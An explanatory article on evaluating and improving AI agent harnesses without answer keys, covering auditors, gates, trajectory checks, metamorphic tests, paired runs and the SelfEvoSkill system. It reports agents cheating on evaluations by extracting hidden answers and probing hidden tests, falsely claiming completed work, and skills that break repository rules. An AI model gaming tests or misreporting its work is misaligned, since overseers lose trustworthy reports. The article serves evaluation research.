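# Improving AI agents without an answer key: comparing and auditing their runs

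## What it means to improve an agent without an answer key

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line and using the results to choose its next step. Each attempt leaves a full record of the messages, the reasoning the model shows, the tool calls and their results, and the final files or answer. Researchers call this record a trajectory or a run. Developers usually improve an agent by checking its runs against ground truth, a trusted source (hidden tests, a reference answer, a verified final state) that determines whether an attempt succeeded. Improving an agent without an answer key means using the contents of its runs to make it better at its tasks when no such source is available.

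Most of this work changes the harness and leaves the model as it is. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory, skills and control logic. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skills can also do harm. *SELFEVOSKILL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for the version-control system Git that contains an instruction to push changes straight to the default branch, even though the repository's rules require a separate branch and a pull request.

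An invented case shows the same situation in office work. A company uses an agent to reconcile supplier invoices. For each task, the agent receives a folder with a supplier's invoices, purchase orders, delivery notes and a ledger extract. It writes a file listing which invoices to pay and how much, and which to hold and why. The company has kept the folders and runs from 40 past tasks, but nobody recorded which reconciliations were correct. A developer proposes a skill that explains how to treat partial deliveries and credit notes, and the company wants to know whether the agent does better with it.

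### The improvement loop

Nearly all methods for improving a harness follow the same loop. A person or, often, another model proposes a change, the agent runs with it, and something judges the runs. A step called the gate then accepts or rejects the change, and the next round starts from the version that was kept.

This loop normally uses labels to diagnose failures, to decide at the gate whether to accept an edit, and to choose which version to build on. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses them for all three. Before the loop starts, the agent attempts each training task with the correct answer provided, and a separate evaluation agent checks that the run reached the answer through real steps and did not just repeat it. During the loop, the evaluation agent compares the ordinary runs with the known answers to find the failures. An optimising agent then compares each failed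 run with the successful one to find the first action where they differ, on the reasoning that later differences are mostly consequences of the first. It groups the failures by cause and proposes edits to the harness. The gate accepts an edit only if accuracy rises on the current batch of tasks without falling on recent batches. After each pass through the training tasks, accuracy on a held-out validation set determines which of the accepted versions the next pass starts from.

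Without the answers, all of these steps become unreliable, including the first, since the system no longer knows which runs failed. The loss is probably most serious at the gate. *VACE* (2026), which describes a system that alternates between training a model and revising its harness, reports that proposed revisions can lower validation performance, so a loop that keeps every plausible edit will sometimes make the agent worse. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) also treats the gate as the main difficulty, because models generate changes easily, but an apparent gain may be a measurement artifact or may come from an edit that fits only the tasks it was tuned on.

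A loop can still run without labels if other evidence takes their place. *Evolving Agents in the Dark* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent look for errors within its past runs and for disagreements between repeated runs. It also replaces the accuracy gate with the agent's own preference between an old run and a new one. The central question of the field is whether such substitutes can be trusted.

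### The problem stated formally

Write $M$ for the model, which stays fixed, and $H$ for the harness. On a task $x$ the agent produces a trajectory $\tau$, and a reward $R(\tau, x)$, here between 0 and 1, measures how well the attempt went. The aim is to find the harness with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_{H} J(H), \qquad J(H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X},\ \tau \sim \pi_{M,H}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(\tau, x)\big]$$

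Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the distribution of tasks and $\pi_{M,H}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of runs that the model and harness produce on task $x$. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) states essentially the same objective for the ordinary case, where the optimiser can read $R$. In that paper, a coding agent inspects earlier harness code, scores and execution records to propose revisions, and the final harness is chosen by its performance on a validation set.

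Without an answer key, the objective stays the same, but the improvement procedure may use less information. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the procedure may use the task description, the workspace (the files and data the agent works on), the original and revised versions of the skill, and the runs and any files they produced. It may not use $R$, results on a held-out validation set, reference solutions, the output of a benchmark's checker, or any pass-or-fail feedback from a source with access to the answer. It may still check requirements stated explicitly in the task. For example, if the invoice task requires a file with five named columns, a program may test for those columns.

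The average in $J(H)$ covers variation between runs and between tasks. The same agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Comparing one run before a change with one run after it therefore gives only weak evidence of the change's effect. As for tasks, Pan and colleagues want a harness that does well on future ones, whereas Gao and colleagues revise a skill for one task at a time and average only over runs of that task. A skill improved this way may still fail on other tasks. For example, a skill that handles one supplier's credit notes perfectly may confuse the agent when the next supplier numbers them differently.

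### Why the labels are missing

Cost is the most common reason for not having an answer key. Someone who understands the work has to examine each run. Anthropic lists human grading as the most trustworthy kind, but also as slow, expensive and often dependent on experts. An accountant could work through the 40 invoice folders by hand, but repeating that for every proposed change, and for several runs of each task, would cost more than the agent saves.

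Labels also arrive late. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Grades the Grader?* that deployed systems get them a few at a time, from demonstrations and incident reviews. A supplier may dispute a payment two months after the agent approved it, and a supplier who was overpaid may never mention it. The errors the company learns about are therefore a skewed sample of the errors that occurred.

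In other cases the check itself would do damage. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that in deployment the environment is the production system, so developers must avoid tests that issue real refunds or place real orders.

Some tasks have no single right answer. Experts can disagree about whether a research summary is comprehensive, as Anthropic notes, and the reference material changes while the agent works. Even careful accountants can disagree about an invoice, with one holding it over a small freight surcharge that another would pay.

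These obstacles seldom rule out reference answers altogether. Anthropic advises developers that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a great start for an evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues build a method around ten tasks with reference answers. An anchor set is a small collection of trusted cases like theirs, used to test or steer the judge rather than to grade the agent overall. Most teams who say they have no answer key could produce one for a handful of tasks, but they lack one for the hundreds of runs that a working loop needs.

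### Kinds of judgement, and how they fail

An auditor is a model, with or without tools, that reads a trajectory and returns a verdict, a score or a diagnosis. It may judge the outcome, the process or both. The outcome is the state of the world at the end of the run. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. To judge the process, the auditor looks at the steps, such as whether the invoice agent opened the delivery notes before approving payment. The two judgements can differ, because an agent may reach the right total despite careless work, or work carefully and still fail because a scanned page was illegible.

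Judgements can also be absolute or pairwise. An absolute judgement gives one run a pass, a fail or a number. A pairwise comparison decides only which of two runs of the same task is better, so the auditor does not have to hold a fixed standard across tasks, but the better run may still be wrong. The runs being compared need not be paired runs, which are two runs of one task that differ only in the thing under test, such as one with the new invoice skill and one without it. An auditor can judge paired runs by comparison or one at a time. For either kind of judgement, the developer may supply a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for the auditor to apply.

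An auditor that gives verdicts can accept a failed run (a false pass) or reject a successful one (a false fail). Quinn and colleagues treat the false pass as the dangerous error, because it certifies a broken agent, while a false fail leads only to a retry or a discarded sample. That is reasonable for an auditor that screens finished work. Inside an improvement loop, a false fail can do more harm, since it may cause a useful change to be thrown away or prompt a search for a fault that does not exist.

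Some arithmetic shows when these errors mislead the loop. Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $f$ the share of failed runs that the auditor passes, and $g$ the share of successful runs that it fails. The auditor then reports a pass rate of

$$q = p(1-g) + (1-p)f = f + p(1-f-g).$$

If a change raises $p$ and leaves $f$ and $g$ alone, the reported rate also rises, as long as $f + g$ is below 1. The auditor understates the gain but gets its direction right. The comparison can go wrong when the change affects $f$. Suppose the invoice agent truly succeeds on 20 of the 40 tasks, and the auditor has $f = 0.3$ and $g = 0.1$. It passes 18 of the good runs and 6 of the bad ones, 24 in all. Now suppose a new skill repairs no tasks but teaches the agent to close every file with a statement that all totals agree, and $f$ rises to 0.5. The auditor now passes 28 runs. A skill that repaired four tasks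 without changing the error rates would raise the expected count only to about 26, so the cosmetic skill would rank higher at the gate.

This is a small instance of reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting how it is computed, without doing the task better. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful when people or programs start to optimise for it. Neither requires the agent to intend it. A loop that tries many changes and keeps those with the highest scores will select for whatever the auditor overrates, and auditors are known to overrate runs that are confident but wrong.

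### From human preferences to AI feedback

Learning from comparisons between runs predates language-model agents. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, normally needs a reward function that scores its behaviour, and writing one takes considerable effort and may still miss what the designer wants. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead asks a person to compare two runs, called trajectories, or segments of them, and say which is better. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) credits Christiano and colleagues with scaling this approach to modern deep learning in 2017. The usual method fits a reward function $r$ to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers trajectory $i$ to trajectory $j$ at $\mathrm{logistic}\big(\sum_t r^i_t - \sum_t r^j_t\big)$, where each sum is the total reward over one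 trajectory's steps. A second stage then trains the program to maximise the fitted reward. The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, so comparisons show which run people prefer but not whether either was good enough. Kang and colleagues also warn that the second stage may exploit loopholes in a badly calibrated reward function.

Developers of language models adopted the method and then replaced part of the human labour. They used reward models fitted to human comparisons to train systems that summarise text and follow instructions. From 2022, constitutional AI supplemented or replaced human critiques and preferences with a model's own, and by 2024 "self-rewarding" models were generating the rewards for their own training. Quinn and colleagues, who review this work, caution that research on self-correction found that revising an answer helps when outside feedback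 is available, but can fail or even do harm when the model grades itself. Most of these methods changed the model's weights, whereas harness improvement usually leaves them fixed and edits text and code. This makes each change easier to read and undo, but the judge may still overlook the same errors as the agent it judges.

### What an answer key leaves open

Runs still need to be examined when there is an answer key. A key can mark good work as wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a simulated airline booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution served the user better. A key can also include requirements that the task never mentioned. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, showed that a task might ask for a script without naming a file path while its tests required a particular one.

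The opposite error can be larger. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. When METR counted these attempts as failures, its standard practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because this left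 several of the most informative long tasks without data.

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR states that the review did not alter its conclusions. The estimates use the same model and the same recorded attempts, yet they differ by a factor of more than twenty because of a decision about what counts as doing the task. The invoice company would face that decision even if it paid an accountant to write down the correct totals for all 40 folders. An agent that copied the figures from an old payment file it found in a folder would match every total without reconciling any invoices.

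## Evidence that can be checked without knowing the right answer

If an agent copies its totals from an old payment file, the log of its tool calls shows that it opened that file and never opened the delivery notes. A program can detect this without having the correct totals. Checks like this take little compute and give the same result every time, so developers can run them before using a model to judge the run.

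### Requirements stated in the task

The simplest checks come from the task's instructions. Gao and colleagues write these checks once, before they revise a skill. The checks cover required files, column headings, allowed values and figures that a program can recompute.

Besides the five named columns, the invoice instructions might require the file to list every invoice in the folder once, mark each as "pay" or "hold", and give a reason for each hold. A program can test all of that, and can also add up the payments and compare the sum with the total the agent reported. These tests catch a forgotten invoice, a duplicated line or an arithmetic slip.

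These checks miss wrong decisions that are correctly formatted. A file can pass every test and still include payment for 100 chairs when only 60 arrived. If the instructions limit payment to delivered goods, and the delivery notes are structured data rather than scans, a program could also recompute the amount owed. But each such rule brings the checks closer to an answer key and takes more of an accountant's time. Checks based on the instructions also won't cover freight surcharges if the instructions omit them.

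### Errors during the run

A log also records failed tool calls, timeouts, missing files and runs that stopped without producing anything. If the document reader fails on a delivery note and the agent approves the invoice anyway, a program can find such cases by listing the approved invoices whose delivery notes the agent never opened.

An error message alone doesn't show that a run failed. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) deliberately made tools fail while agents worked on simulated scheduling, travel, customer-support and shopping tasks. ReAct agents, which alternate reasoning with tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion agents, which also reflect on failures, recovered from 35 of 52. Rejecting every run that contains an error would discard many runs in which the agent recovered.

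Some faults, such as the shortened responses and out-of-date data on Gupta's list, produce no error message. If a ledger search returns only the first 100 of 140 entries without a warning, the log shows no error, and the agent may pay an invoice twice if the first payment is among the missing entries.

### The final state of files and databases

An agent's report of its run often contradicts the state the run leaves behind. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark that grades the final state of a database. A program searched the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs for claims of completion. In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of failures ended with such a claim. One airline agent reported a refund of $686 that was not in the database. Human readers agreed with 91.5% of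 the program's labels in a sample of 200.

The rate was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user can also check the state. This may be because independent checking discourages false claims, but Advani treats that explanation as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from one domain and 15 cases.

Unlike the tau2-bench grader, the invoice company doesn't have the correct final state to check against, but it can still compare the agent's claims with the actual state. If the agent reports four holds in its closing message, the file should contain four. Advani's second data set suggests a simpler test. It comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. Runs that falsely reported success there tended to read data repeatedly and then finish without changing anything. If a task requires a change and the agent made none, the run has failed, whatever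 the agent reports.

Another check is to compare snapshots taken before and after the run. In the invoice task, the agent should create one file and change nothing else, so the comparison would show if it had edited the ledger extract to make the totals agree. It would not reveal a bad decision that the agent recorded faithfully, or an action that changes nothing, such as opening another supplier's bank details.

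### Relations that must hold between runs

All of these checks examine one run at a time. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, compares the outputs of different runs. Software testers use it when they have no test oracle, which is a mechanism that decides whether an output is correct. They call this lack the oracle problem. As *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains, the tester changes a source input in a defined way to make a follow-up input, runs the program on both, and reports a failure if the two outputs don't have the expected relation. The same relation can be used for any number of tests.

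For an agent, let $s(x)$ be the final state it leaves after task $x$. A metamorphic relation pairs a change to the task, $\varphi$, with the change it should cause in the final state, $\psi$:

$$s(\varphi(x)) = \psi(s(x)).$$

Gupta uses this form because two runs may reach the same state through different steps and with differently worded answers. In most of the benchmark's relations, $\psi$ changes nothing, so a reworded request should lead to the same booking. The invoice company could use both kinds of relation.

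| Change to the folder | Required effect on the output file | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the documents and shuffle their order | None | Decisions that depend on file order |
| Add an advertising brochure | None | Distraction by irrelevant papers |
| Remove the delivery note for an approved invoice | The invoice moves to "hold" | Approval without proof of delivery |
| Add a $100 credit note against an approved invoice | The payment falls by $100 | Credit notes ignored or counted twice |

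The last two rows assume that company rules require proof of delivery and immediate deduction of credit notes. These tests are also harder to pass. An agent that pays every invoice in full will pass the first two perfectly, because it makes the same mistake each time.

Most of the large experiments test language models on single questions. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests of three models, using 36 relations. *LLMORPH* (Cho and Ruberto, 2026) describes the tool and lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old. There is less evidence for agents. Gupta found that the success rate of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the task descriptions included paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. That experiment used only 20 tasks,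 and its graders knew the goal of each one. Without such graders, a developer has to compare the final states of the original and altered runs directly.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a broken relation may require further analysis. When two outputs should match and don't, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't identify which. The change to the input may also have accidentally altered the task's meaning. An agent's outputs can also vary between runs on the same input. If the invoice agent's outputs already differ between runs on 10% of unchanged folders, a 12% violation rate after shuffling is almost no evidence that shuffling affects them.

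### Where the evidence comes from

In a transcript, the agent writes the messages and the visible reasoning, while the harness records the tool calls and their results. If the agent writes "I checked all the delivery notes," a reader can compare that claim with the log of file reads, which lists the notes it opened.

A database record isn't independent evidence if the agent being checked wrote it. AppWorld agents write their own "success" or "fail" status to a database, and Advani found that two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the result. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they still wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs where they recorded a status.

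Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed HarnessAudit, a framework for auditing agents and teams of agents, to avoid relying on such reports. Before a run, it derives audit files from the task specification. These contain rules about which tools and records each agent may use, limits on what agents may tell one another, and checkpoints for completion. The agents never see these files. During the run, the framework records tool calls and messages in a log that only accepts new entries, and it saves the final state of the database or workspace. Scoring starts only after the run ends. A program compares the log with the access rules, and because the matching is deterministic, anyone can repeat it later without rerunning the agent.

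Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness on 210 tasks. The most common problem was using a suitable tool on the wrong record, as an invoice agent would if it searched the right ledger for the wrong supplier. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code had the highest completion score, 0.82 out of 1, but scored only 0.21 for staying within its permitted resources. Gemini 3.1 Pro in another harness, OpenClaw, scored 0.56 for completion and 0.71 for resources. The scoring somewhat exaggerates such contrasts, because an agent that does more has more chances to lose points. Each serious violation lowers the score by 0.30 and each minor one by 0.15, repeats count in full, and calling a harmless but unnecessary tool is a minor violation.

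HarnessAudit still relies partly on an answer key, because the benchmark's creators prepared the completion checkpoints and the lists of valid tool calls. The invoice company could borrow its access rules and its way of collecting evidence, but not its completion scores. Liu and colleagues' claim that agents cannot manipulate the evidence channels is more convincing for some channels than for others. For command-line agents such as Claude Code, the framework reads the harness's own session files after the run. An agent with command-line access might be able to edit these files unless the developer prevents it.

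### A loop that mistook stagnation for progress

Independent records are useful only if the gate uses them. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a consumer web service that ran an autonomous agent loop for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop judged its own work from the transcript and accepted a cycle if it had produced a new analytical framing. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, the records of visits, sign-ups, payments and search indexing stayed at zero or flat. The agent recognised the stagnation, but its analysis of the stagnation also counted as new analysis, so the loop continued.

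Park and Choi propose an evaluator with three properties. It runs as a separately scheduled process, outside the agent's session. It reads databases, version history and web analytics directly and ignores the transcript. It also rewards outcomes rather than activity, because even an evaluator with perfect access to the records would accept idle cycles if its rule rewarded analysis. After the service adopted such an evaluator, the agent shifted from writing analyses to shipping changes in the next cycles.

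This case shows that the failure can happen, but it is weak evidence for the remedy. It covers a single anonymised deployment with no comparison loop, and the service changed the evaluator and the reward rule at the same time. The reported improvement is also in the agent's behaviour rather than in the number of people who signed up.

A controlled pilot provides somewhat better evidence. An agent edited a sign-up website, and a simulator that the agent could not access calculated the number of sign-ups from the site's features. The average at the start was 33.3 sign-ups. The pilot tested three kinds of gate, with three runs of six cycles for each. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

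| What the gate relied on | Useless or harmful changes accepted | Real improvements accepted | Mean final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files and edits | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The stronger model approved one redesign as clean and easy to use, but sign-ups fell by 23. It did much better on a second task, accepting no useless changes. In that task, it could check the files to see whether the page met five stated requirements, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. So the model could judge what the files contained but couldn't tell from them how visitors would respond.

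The size of the effect remains uncertain. The manuscript is a preliminary draft that covers one agent model and very few runs, and Park and Choi chose the page features that their simulated users responded to. The simulator gate's error rates are zero by definition. Park and Choi also changed the headline measure after registering their plan. Under the original wording, which counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, all three gates score zero. The draft is also inconsistent about whether the agent proposed bad changes equally often under each gate.

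Outcome measures also miss some problems. When the agent removed a step that verified sign-ups, the number of sign-ups rose by 7, and the judging model reasonably criticized the extra ones as unverified. The invoice company could make a similar mistake by rewarding a drop in supplier disputes, since paying every invoice in full would end most of them.

### What a clean result means

If every successful run must pass a check, a run that fails it has failed. A pass doesn't prove success unless the task's stated requirements cover everything that matters, which is rare. Well-chosen checks reject few good runs, so the error rate $g$ is close to 0, but $f$, the share of bad runs that pass, may be large, and the company doesn't know its value.

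Suppose the agent gets 20 of the 40 invoice folders wrong and the checks catch 8 of them, with no false alarms. The other 32 runs pass every check, but 12 of them (37.5%) are still wrong, and the checks can't distinguish those from the 20 correct runs. The company can add a check for each new kind of defect it discovers, but not for defects nobody has noticed. Passing every check therefore means only that no known defect was found.

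## Running the agent with and without a change

Checks on files and logs can show that a run went wrong, but not whether a skill contributed. Suppose the invoice agent, with the new skill loaded, withholds payment for 40 chairs that never arrived. The skill explains partial deliveries, but the agent might have withheld the payment without it. Similarly, if the agent makes a mistake with the skill loaded, it might have made the same mistake without it. To find out, the developer has to run the agent on the same folder without the skill and compare the two runs.

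In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) found that a record of successes can be very misleading. They had a model answer each of 240 questions from a logic benchmark and a medical-calculation benchmark, once with a relevant skill and once without.

| | Correct without the skill | Wrong without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with the skill** | 204 | 23 |
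| **Wrong with the skill** | 7 | 6 |

With the skills, the model answered 227 questions correctly, or 94.6%, but it answered 204 of those correctly without them too. It gained 23 correct answers and lost 7, a net gain of 16 questions, or 6.7 percentage points. The model didn't use tools, so the percentages may not carry over to agents. The reasoning still applies to them, because a task that an agent completes with or without the skill raises its success rate but isn't evidence that the skill helped.

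The paired results also helped decide when to load a skill. On 160 new questions, a simple rule based on these results reached 91.3% accuracy and loaded a skill for 26.3% of the questions. A language model that decided without past results was equally accurate but loaded a skill for 98.8% of the questions.

### Setting up a matched pair

A pair isolates what the skill does only if both runs have the same task, starting state and settings. The quantity of interest is the skill's effect on the expected reward for task $x$:

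$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau, x) \mid \text{skill loaded}] - \mathbb{E}[R(\tau, x) \mid \text{skill absent}].$$

One pair gives a poor estimate of this difference. If the agent succeeds on a folder 75% of the time with or without the skill, the two results will differ in 37.5% of pairs (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even though the skill has no effect. Pairing removes variation in difficulty between folders but not variation between runs.

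For the invoice company, the procedure would be:

1. Make two copies of the folder from one snapshot, and clear the agent's memory and any files left by earlier runs.
2. Use the same model version, harness, tools, task prompt and time limit for both runs.
3. Install the skill for one run and remove every trace of it from the other.
4. Start the runs at about the same time, in random order.
5. Log everything, including whether the agent opened the skill.
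6. Apply the same checks to both runs, and hide from any human or model judge which run had the skill.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows most of this procedure for coding tasks. Both runs start from copies of one container, so they have the same installed software, processor and memory limits, and command timeouts. The researchers delete any existing skills. The timing of the runs matters because a company that hosts a model may update it without notice. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reuses earlier no-skill runs for some of its comparisons, and acknowledges that the hosted model may have changed before the runs with skills.

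The developer also has to decide how the agent gets the skill. Han and colleagues load its full text at the start of the prompt, which tests the instructions themselves. But in normal use, an agent often must choose from a library. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) therefore runs each task with no skill, with skills that a person selected, and with a library from which the agent selects its own. The prompt is the same each time and names no skill. The difference in results between the last two conditions measures how much worse the agent does when it has to find the right skill itself. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) similarly tests a skill alone and then among decoys, keeping the decoys in place for both runs of the pair. If the invoice company plans to install its new skill beside 30 others, it should also test the skill with those others installed.

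Removing the skill is safer than telling the agent to ignore it. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) leaves the skill installed in the no-skill condition and adds an instruction not to open any skill file. The two runs then have different prompts, and the added instruction might change how the agent works. The paper prints the instruction in full because the wording affects whether the comparison is valid.

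*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* keeps runs that hit a limit, end in an agent error or never open the skill, and excludes only those that the surrounding system broke. This is sensible because a long skill may itself cause a timeout. Also, if the agent opens the skill mainly for difficult folders, dropping runs that never open it would leave an unusually difficult set. Comparing a pair of runs measures the combined effect of everything that changed between them, so *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) treats several skills attached to one task as a single bundle.

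### How many pairs it takes

Suppose the company runs the agent on all 40 folders with and without its new skill. It finds no difference between the two runs on 28 folders. On the other 12, the run with the skill is better 9 times and worse 3 times. These verdicts could come from the checks on files and logs, or from a model that compares the runs.

The sign test asks how often a useless skill would produce a split at least this uneven. If the skill has no effect, each of the 12 differing pairs is equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss. The probability is

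$$p = 2\sum_{k=9}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{12} = 2 \times \frac{220 + 66 + 12 + 1}{4096} \approx 0.15.$$

The factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits against the skill. With 10 of 12 in favour, $p$ would be $2 \times 79/4096$, or about 0.04. A single folder can therefore move the result across the usual 0.05 threshold, so the company shouldn't give much weight to which side it falls on.

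The skill may still help, despite the $p$ of 0.15. The net gain is 6 folders out of 40, or 15 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 31. If the skill really wins three-quarters of the pairs that differ, the company would need about 30 such pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. That would take about 100 folders at the current rate of 12 differing pairs per 40 folders.

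Running the same 40 folders again would reduce the noise but wouldn't add new folders, so the company should average the runs for each folder before testing. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* does this with five runs per task for each set of skills and either five or ten without skills. The company could then use the sign-flip test that Han and colleagues apply, which accounts for the size of each difference. If a skill has no effect, swapping the labels "with" and "without" in any pair flips the sign of its difference and gives an equally likely result. Han and colleagues have ten differences per skill, which give 1,024 possible patterns of plus and minus signs. The $p$-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

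The test covered 98 public skills for software engineering, with ten tasks per skill and four combinations of model and harness, for a total of 3,920 pairs of runs with and without the skill. In 69.2% of the pairs, the checks gave identical results. The average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% without the skill to 76.9% with it. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and the other 92 had no detectable effect. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* also reports only a small average gain for every model on 607 tasks.

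Even the six significant results need caution, because 98 tests with a threshold of 0.05 could produce about five by chance even if none of the skills had any effect. The evidence is better for one skill, viper-configuration, which raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 points. It helped in all four combinations and on nine of its ten tasks. Judging from the logs, this may be because its tasks call for a particular library for program settings, which half of the runs without the skill never added. Han and colleagues also found that 40 of the 98 skills helped under one harness and hurt under another running the same model. They conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on the setup. That may be true, but noise would produce the same reversal about half the time for skills with no effect.

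None of these tests can detect a biased judge. If the judge favors statements about matching totals, the cosmetic skill that only adds such a statement could win 10 of 12 pairs without fixing any invoices.

### How SelfEvoSkill turns differences into edits

A sign test can help decide whether to keep a skill, but it doesn't show which part of the skill to change. Gao and colleagues use the differences within each pair of runs to work that out. Their system, SelfEvoSkill (called SkillAudit in an earlier version of the paper), revises a skill for one task over at most five rounds of paired runs, without access to the benchmark's tests or scores.

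The system builds checks for the task's stated requirements without looking at the skill or at any run. It locks these checks before the first edit so that later revisions can't weaken them.

In each round, the agent attempts the task with and without the current skill. An auditor called PACE then reads both trajectories and the skill. It consists of twelve prompt templates for a language model, which cover four dimensions:

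| Dimension | What PACE examines | What it might find in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Process adherence | Whether the agent followed the skill's steps | The agent read the credit notes first, as the skill instructs |
| Artifact evidence | Whether the files from both runs meet the task's requirements | Only the run with the skill gave a reason for every hold |
| Consistency | Whether the skill fits the task's data and output format | The skill refers to a ledger column that doesn't exist |
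| Effectiveness delta | What the agent did differently with the skill | The agent opened the delivery notes only with the skill |

The system combines these judgements in a fixed order of precedence. If any judgement is *hurt*, the verdict is *hurt*. Otherwise, the verdict is based on the output files if they settle the comparison. If they don't, it is *helped* or *inert*, depending on the majority of the remaining judgements. This order protects a working skill from bad edits, but it also means that one false alarm is enough to produce a wrong verdict. If the judgement on each of the four dimensions were falsely *hurt* 5% of the time, independently of the others, 18.5% of rounds would end in a false *hurt* verdict.

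PACE also marks passages of the skill to change and passages to protect. After the first pair, it chooses a mode that determines how freely it may edit, and it never changes that mode. If the skill clearly helped, PACE chooses Refine, which lets it delete unused text, clarify instructions and correct small defects. If the skill did harm, PACE chooses Repair, which lets it replace a conflicting procedure with steps from the run without the skill and then add missing details. If the skill made little difference, PACE chooses Refine when the diagnosis finds redundant or ambiguous passages, and Repair when it finds missing information or a conflict that runs through the whole workflow.

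The next pair of runs tests the edited skill. If the verdict is *hurt*, or if the run with the skill fails a locked check, the system restores the last accepted version. A failed check has this effect regardless of PACE's result. The original skill has no earlier version to restore, so the system only records its failures and can still choose Repair. If the run without the skill is too incoherent to serve as a reference, the system stops borrowing steps from it until a later pair is more useful.

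Gao and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, for the agent's runs, the audits and the edits, so the auditor may share the agent's blind spots.

### Examples of revised skills

In one task, data-to-d3, the agent must build a web page with a bubble chart of companies linked to a table. The 188-line skill supplied with the task contradicted it by specifying a particular version of the charting library D3, recommending a different output folder and discouraging live simulation. SelfEvoSkill removed the conflicting passages before the first pair of runs. In that pair, the run without the skill passed all 13 checks, while the run with it failed one because the agent had changed the capitalization of the column headings. The system undid its edit and then cut the skill to 48 lines, mostly patterns for tooltips and mouse clicks. In the third round, the run with the skill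 passed all 13 checks and the run without it passed 12, so the verdict was *helped*. The system later added a two-line reminder to copy labels exactly. The benchmark score rose from 0 with the original skill to 1 with the revised one.

The no-skill run passed 13 checks in the first round and 12 in the third, although nothing in that condition had changed. The earlier version describes the same pattern in two other tasks, a software security audit and a conversion of laboratory units. In each, both runs passed every check in the first round, the no-skill run failed in the second, and the loop stopped with a verdict of *helped*. The skills may well have supplied something that the agent sometimes forgets, but a loop that stops when a pair of runs favours the skill will sometimes stop on a difference due to chance.

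A fourth example gives clearer evidence of harm. The task was to put a spreadsheet table into a slide presentation while preserving six formulas. The skill required the agent to run a recalculation script whenever it used formulas, and in the second round that script destroyed all six. The run without the skill preserved them. SelfEvoSkill rolled back and deleted the 52 lines about the script, and the next run with the skill kept all six formulas. The effect on the final score is less clear, because the original skill's score on this task is 0 in the case description but 1 in the table of results by task.

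On paper-anonymizer, an office task, the agent scored 0 both without a skill and with the supplied one. It scored 1 after the skill was revised in Repair mode, so the edits probably helped. On grid-dispatch-operator, an industrial task, the agent scored 0 without a skill, 1 with the supplied skill, and 1 again after the skill was revised in Refine mode. That revision did no visible harm, but the score was already at its maximum, so it could not show an improvement.

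### Results on 89 tasks

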